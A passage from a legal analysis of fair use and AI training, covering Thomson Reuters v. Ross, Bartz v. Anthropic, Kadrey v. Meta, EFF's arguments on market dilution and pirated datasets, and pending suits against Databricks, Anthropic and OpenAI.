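Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data, a position Walsh had opposed in 2023. The Copyright Office had asked whether developers should have to get owners' consent and whether that was feasible. Walsh replied in EFF's filing that developers could not ask every owner, particularly because copyright arises automatically as soon as someone records a work. It therefore covers vast amounts of amateur material that nobody has ever offered for sale.

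She also argued that a consent requirement would favor large firms, because only companies that already had a large collection of images, or could make a deal with one that did, could train a model. She expected this to lead to higher prices, worse service, weaker security, and a narrower range of expression in what the tools learned and what people could make with them.

The facts of *Ross* support the argument about competition but not the one about millions of unknown owners. Ross wanted material from a single well-known company, Thomson Reuters, which could say yes or no. Thomson Reuters was also the established firm in the market, and by its own account it refused a start-up that wanted to compete with it. Walsh described the same danger to competition, but with pictures as the scarce resource instead of legal summaries. Thomson Reuters can answer that Ross was free to pay for its own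 questions, as Westlaw pays for its headnotes.

The Office had also asked whether owners should be able to object to training. "There is no opting out of fair use," Walsh wrote, because fair use needs no permission. She added that owners cannot withdraw the unprotected ideas in their works either. Her argument is correct, but it assumes the use is fair, so it gives a court no reason to find that it is.

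Licensing deals have since weakened her argument about feasibility. OpenAI had already licensed part of the Associated Press's news archive in July 2023, before Walsh filed her answers. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work. These deals show that developers can get consent for large, organized catalogues, but not that they could get it for the billions of pictures and posts on the open web. Because most of the deals involve large companies on both sides, they also do little to address Walsh's concern about competition.

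Counting lost training fees as harm is also circular, as Sag told the Senate, because a developer owes a fee only if the use was not fair. Both judges in the 2025 book cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, refused to count those losses.

Courts have tried to limit the circularity while still counting some lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy. Under that test, every new training deal strengthens copyright owners' case. But a developer may sign a deal because it fears a lawsuit or wants well-organized files and regular updates, so a deal is weak evidence that the law required one.

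The circularity objection would not have changed the outcome for Ross, because Bibas also found that Ross threatened sales of Westlaw itself. That harm does not depend on anyone selling training licences.

### What the ruling means for Walsh's premises

The Third Circuit's decision is hard to reconcile with Walsh's principle that the law must usually allow the steps toward a lawful use, at least where the end result competes with the copyright owner. Ross's product was clearly lawful in itself because it gave people extracts from public domain judicial opinions, but Ross was still liable for a step it took to build the product.

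Ross used software to observe which passages answer which questions, and Walsh bases her first-factor argument on observations of this kind. The court focused instead on the product they were used to build, and found that it did much the same job as Westlaw. A developer in the Third Circuit now has to defend the purpose of the finished tool as well as that of the analysis.

A serious objection to the court's approach to competition is that law firms that left Westlaw for Ross wanted passages from opinions and received none of Thomson Reuters's sentences. The courts in *Sega* and the Google Books case did not count lost sales of that kind, and by their reasoning Westlaw's lost subscriptions should not have counted either. The best reply is that Ross used the headnotes to build the rival product and did not need to copy them to get access to the law. Walsh's view and the ruling conflict mainly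 over whether that reply is enough.

The case does not affect other parts of her argument. Ross's tool could not help anyone write or draw something new, so the case did not test her claim that a generative model deserves more latitude because people use it to create. It also did not involve memorized works, imitations of an artist's style or users who steer a model into infringement. Ross competed directly with the service that contained the headnotes, so the case did not test her view that only the market for the particular work matters.

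Lawyers disagree about how far the decision will reach. Kevin Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues for the Copyright Alliance that the decision is bad news for developers of generative models. Hansen, writing for Authors Alliance, also objects to this part of the ruling, which he calls a disservice to fair use. The panel stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in the pending suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

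Judges in those suits can treat the decision as persuasive, but it binds only federal courts within the Third Circuit, mainly those in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The Stable Diffusion cases are in California, where *Sega* is still binding.

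## Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta: training on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether developers may train generative models on books without permission. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that other developers who do the same thing will often lose. Both judges agreed with Walsh that training has a transformative purpose. They disagreed about market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-written books can count as harm to the market for the books used in training, even if the new books copy nothing from them.

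### Alsup's three rulings

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic had collected its books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, which held 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, bringing its total to more than seven million pirated copies. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the pirated copies and the scans in a central library, which it planned to keep forever, and chose sets of books from it for training.

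The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic, which argued that it had copied their books only for training. Alsup found three separate uses and applied the four factors to each.

| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Nature of the books | Against | Against | Against |
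| Amount taken | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favors fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" and compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book, but they don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own work. He accepted that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books because they were well written, and he assumed that the models had memorized them. Neither point changed the result, because Anthropic's filters kept copied passages from reaching users and the authors did not allege that Claude had produced infringing text for users. Alsup wrote that it would be a different case if Claude had done so.

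Alsup's reasoning supports Walsh's conclusion without relying on her claim that models pick out the least original elements of a work. He found fair use while assuming that Anthropic wanted the authors' expression, so Brauneis's evidence about what developers look for does not undermine his reasoning.

Alsup also answered the objection that had hurt Ross, that the copying was unnecessary. He required only that the copying be reasonably necessary, even if Anthropic could have trained on other books or on none. Training a model takes so much text that using any one book was about as reasonable as using another.

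He approved the scanning for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each printed book and destroyed it, so the scan saved space and made the text searchable without increasing the number of copies. The company did not share the scans with outsiders.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Anthropic said the downloads were justified because they led to training, but it had not trained on every book and had kept copies it never meant to train on again. Alsup held that the library displaced sales of books Anthropic could have bought, "copy for copy". His ruling conflicts with Walsh's principle that the law must usually allow the steps toward a lawful use. He refused to treat a pirated first copy as just another intermediate step, noting that in *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade had bought the game cartridges it studied.

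### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library and the resulting damages. A court can award up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, so the total could have been enormous. In EFF's filing, Walsh had called these statutory damages "draconian" and cited them as a reason for Congress not to rush into new copyright rules for AI.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Barceló (2026) reports in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that the company must also destroy the disputed material. By May 2026, claimants had come forward for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those eligible, according to the news briefing *LLM / Copyright* (2026). That implies about 482,000 eligible works and roughly $3,100 for each, before legal fees. At $150,000 a work, damages could theoretically have reached about $72 billion.

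A federal judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) describes the settlement amount as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. But Anthropic was facing trial over how it had acquired and kept the books, and Alsup had already held that training on them was lawful. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed that holding.

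### Why Meta won

The thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) were mostly well-known novelists, but included the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but found that publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for training. In 2023 it decided to train its Llama models on LibGen instead. In total, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

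Chhabria saw "no serious question" that Meta's use of the books was highly transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, while Llama can edit an email, translate a passage or write computer code. A group of law professors argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading one. Chhabria disagreed, because a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words, and because Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to create something new. He cited *Google v. Oracle* for the second point, as Walsh had done in 2023. He also applied *Warhol* and considered the $460 billion to $1.4 trillion that Meta expected to earn from generative AI over ten years, but this did not tip the first factor against Meta.

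However, Chhabria rejected the idea that training is non-expressive. Meta argued that Llama learns only statistics about word order, word choice, grammar and syntax, but he replied that these are how people express ideas. Llama needs good writing, whereas Google's book search would work equally well on a library of gibberish, so he held that *Sega* and the other intermediate-copying cases did not apply. His reasoning counts against Walsh's account of what models learn, but it had little effect on the result because he gave the second factor little weight.

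Because the first factor strongly favored Meta, the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They argued that Llama could repeat their books, but neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks. A claim over more heavily memorized books, such as the Harry Potter series, might be stronger. The authors also claimed they had lost training fees, but Chhabria refused to count those.

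Chhabria thought the authors could have won on market dilution, but they had not mentioned it in their complaint or their own motion. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. The authors responded with a short passage about AI-written books on Amazon, taken from an expert report. They offered no evidence that Llama could write such books, that these books competed with theirs, or that anyone had bought them instead. They also did not show how much of the competition resulted from training on copyrighted books. A model trained only on works in the public domain might also produce rival novels, so Chhabria wanted a comparison between the two kinds of model.

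His ruling therefore binds only the thirteen authors, and he wrote that it does not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He expected future plaintiffs with better evidence to win often. He thought news articles and typical romance and spy novels were especially vulnerable to AI substitutes. In his view, a developer might still win if, for example, it trained a model for medical research or the plaintiff's readers would not accept an AI substitute. He doubted that AI would hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books, but thought it could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

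### Does market dilution count?

In 2023 the Copyright Office asked whether judges should consider competition with a particular work, with everything by the same author, or with the general class of works. Walsh answered in EFF's comments that section 107 clearly concerns the market for "the copyrighted work" that the developer allegedly infringed.

The Office took a broader view in a draft report of May 2025, concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. It also endorsed the dilution theory, reasoning that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use without limiting the kind of effect, though it acknowledged that the theory was new. The report does not bind courts.

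Walsh's reading of the text is right, but it does not rule out the dilution theory. On that reading, a romance novelist cannot rely on harm to romance novels in general, but she can still argue that readers bought AI-written romances instead of *her* book. Chhabria required that kind of evidence. To defeat the theory, Walsh needs a further argument that such lost sales should not count.

Alsup assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books, but said the authors might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He reasoned that copyright encourages new works and does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the comparison to schoolchildren "inapt" because one person with a model can produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the effort. When a single new novel resembles an old one, the lost sales are usually too small to matter, but he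 thought the scale of AI output changed that. In his view, a romance written by a model still replaces the one a reader would otherwise have bought.

McSherry and Noble addressed the question in the August 2026 Mosaic brief for EFF and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition whose partners include AI developers. Their main example is Naomi Novik, a bestselling fantasy novelist who told Congress in 2014 that she had learned her craft by writing fan fiction. They write that Novik "trained" on other people's fantasy stories and then published novels that competed with them. If possible competition counted against fair use, it would have counted against the fan fiction she learned from writing.

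The example is a good reply to anyone who objects to competition as such. It is less effective against Chhabria, whose theory depends on the volume of competing works and who would probably consider competition from one novelist too small to matter.

Their second example is harder for him. In it, a developer trains a model on one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, along with millions of other works, and somebody uses the model to write romances that Quinn's fans buy instead of hers. Quinn may lose money, but she has no right to stop those books or to be paid for them unless they are substantially similar to her own. McSherry and Noble argue that the harm should not count against the developer either. They add that courts already have secondary liability rules for deciding when a toolmaker is responsible for what users do.

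The best answer to Walsh and EFF is that fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. The developer copied Quinn's whole novel, whatever its users wrote later, and the fourth factor concerns the effects of allowing that copying. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but precedent, especially *Sega* on competition from non-infringing games, favors Walsh and EFF. Chhabria acknowledged that dilution had not been particularly important in earlier copyright cases. He distinguished *Sega* by pointing out that Accolade's games had not benefited from Sega's creative expression, while Llama writes better because it learned from expressive books. His argument for dilution therefore depends on his view of what models learn, which is where he differs most from Walsh.

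### Walsh's prediction about quality

Walsh also gave a practical reason not to worry much about competition. She wrote in EFF's filing that current generative AI systems seemed "limited by their very nature to a relatively low quality of output". She reasoned that a system that imitates common patterns would repeat a genre's themes and would break new artistic ground only by accident or in the hands of a creative person.

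The prediction about quality has failed, and EFF's own 2026 brief contains some of the evidence. Less than two months after Walsh filed her comments, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published Coscientist, a system that uses GPT-4 to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. California news organizations have used OpenAI's models to build a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages of police records. Scientists have tested a drug discovered with generative AI in a randomized trial for a fatal lung disease. The brief's artistic examples fit Walsh's account better, since most involve a creative person using AI as a tool, which she had allowed for.

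There is less evidence about Walsh's expectation that AI would displace low-end work. Chhabria made a similar guess, that famous authors would be fairly safe, but he worried about unknown writers who might become famous later. Those writers' books may be as good as anyone's. Lawyers for authors in the Mosaic and OpenAI suits are relying on a paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues about dilution. OpenAI has asked the court to strike both the paper and an expert report based on it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

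Walsh's legal argument does not depend on the prediction. If authors have no claim to sales lost to non-infringing books, the quality of those books is irrelevant. The prediction matters legally only if courts accept dilution, because better AI writing would then make market harm easier to prove. It also made her policy position easier to hold, since proposing "broader and more flexible tools" than copyright is easier when the expected losses are small. She did not say in the filing what those tools should be.

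### Books from pirate sites

Neither of Walsh's 2023 texts deals with pirated sources. Her general principle would seem to favor the developer, since it justifies copying by the use the copies eventually serve. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy, even if it used the pirated copy immediately for training and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies for other uses.

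Chhabria openly disagreed with him, writing that calling a download piracy assumes the answer, since the purpose of fair use analysis is to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He cited an amicus brief that EFF had filed in support of Meta. He held that the downloading was transformative too, because Meta downloaded the books to train Llama. He still considered the source relevant. If the downloads had helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, that could have counted against Meta, but the authors had no evidence of this.

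The issue is central to the Mosaic case, in which authors are suing Databricks and the AI company MosaicML, which has admitted downloading Books3. The authors argue that a transformative purpose cannot help a defendant who did not obtain its copies lawfully. In their brief for EFF and Chamber of Progress, McSherry and Noble reply that Alsup's doubts were not part of his holding, and that the proposed rule would bring back a test of good faith that the Supreme Court has questioned. They borrow a copyright treatise's example of an undercover reporter who lies to get access to a politician's private papers, and argue that the public should not lose the story because of the lie.

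They also warn about the effect on research. Open datasets such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, inevitably include some infringing material. One study they cite found that developers used Common Crawl for at least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023. Like Walsh, they expect a licensing requirement to favor the largest companies.

This is a strong argument against requiring a lawful source for everything in a dataset. It is weaker against a rule covering only developers who knowingly take books from a pirate library when they could buy them. Such a rule would not affect most web scraping, and Alsup had already distinguished image search engines that copied pirated pictures incidentally while indexing the web. McSherry and Noble would presumably also object to the narrower rule, because it still depends on the developer's conduct in obtaining the books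 rather than its use of them.

### The cases still to be decided

The court moved Judge Charles Breyer's hearing on the Mosaic motions from October 30 to December 18, 2026, by video only, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). He will also consider nine requests to file amicus briefs, including EFF's.

The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They argue that judges have already reached different answers. Chhabria's 2025 ruling did not end the case, because it left open a claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

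A ruling may come sooner in a suit by music publishers who accuse Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee heard the summary judgment motions on October 21, 2026, but has not yet ruled. At that hearing, she seemed open to the fair use defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

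The last summary judgment briefs in the combined suits against OpenAI were due on November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). *Bartz* and *Kadrey* remain the only US decisions on whether training a generative model was fair use. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, has not ruled on the question.
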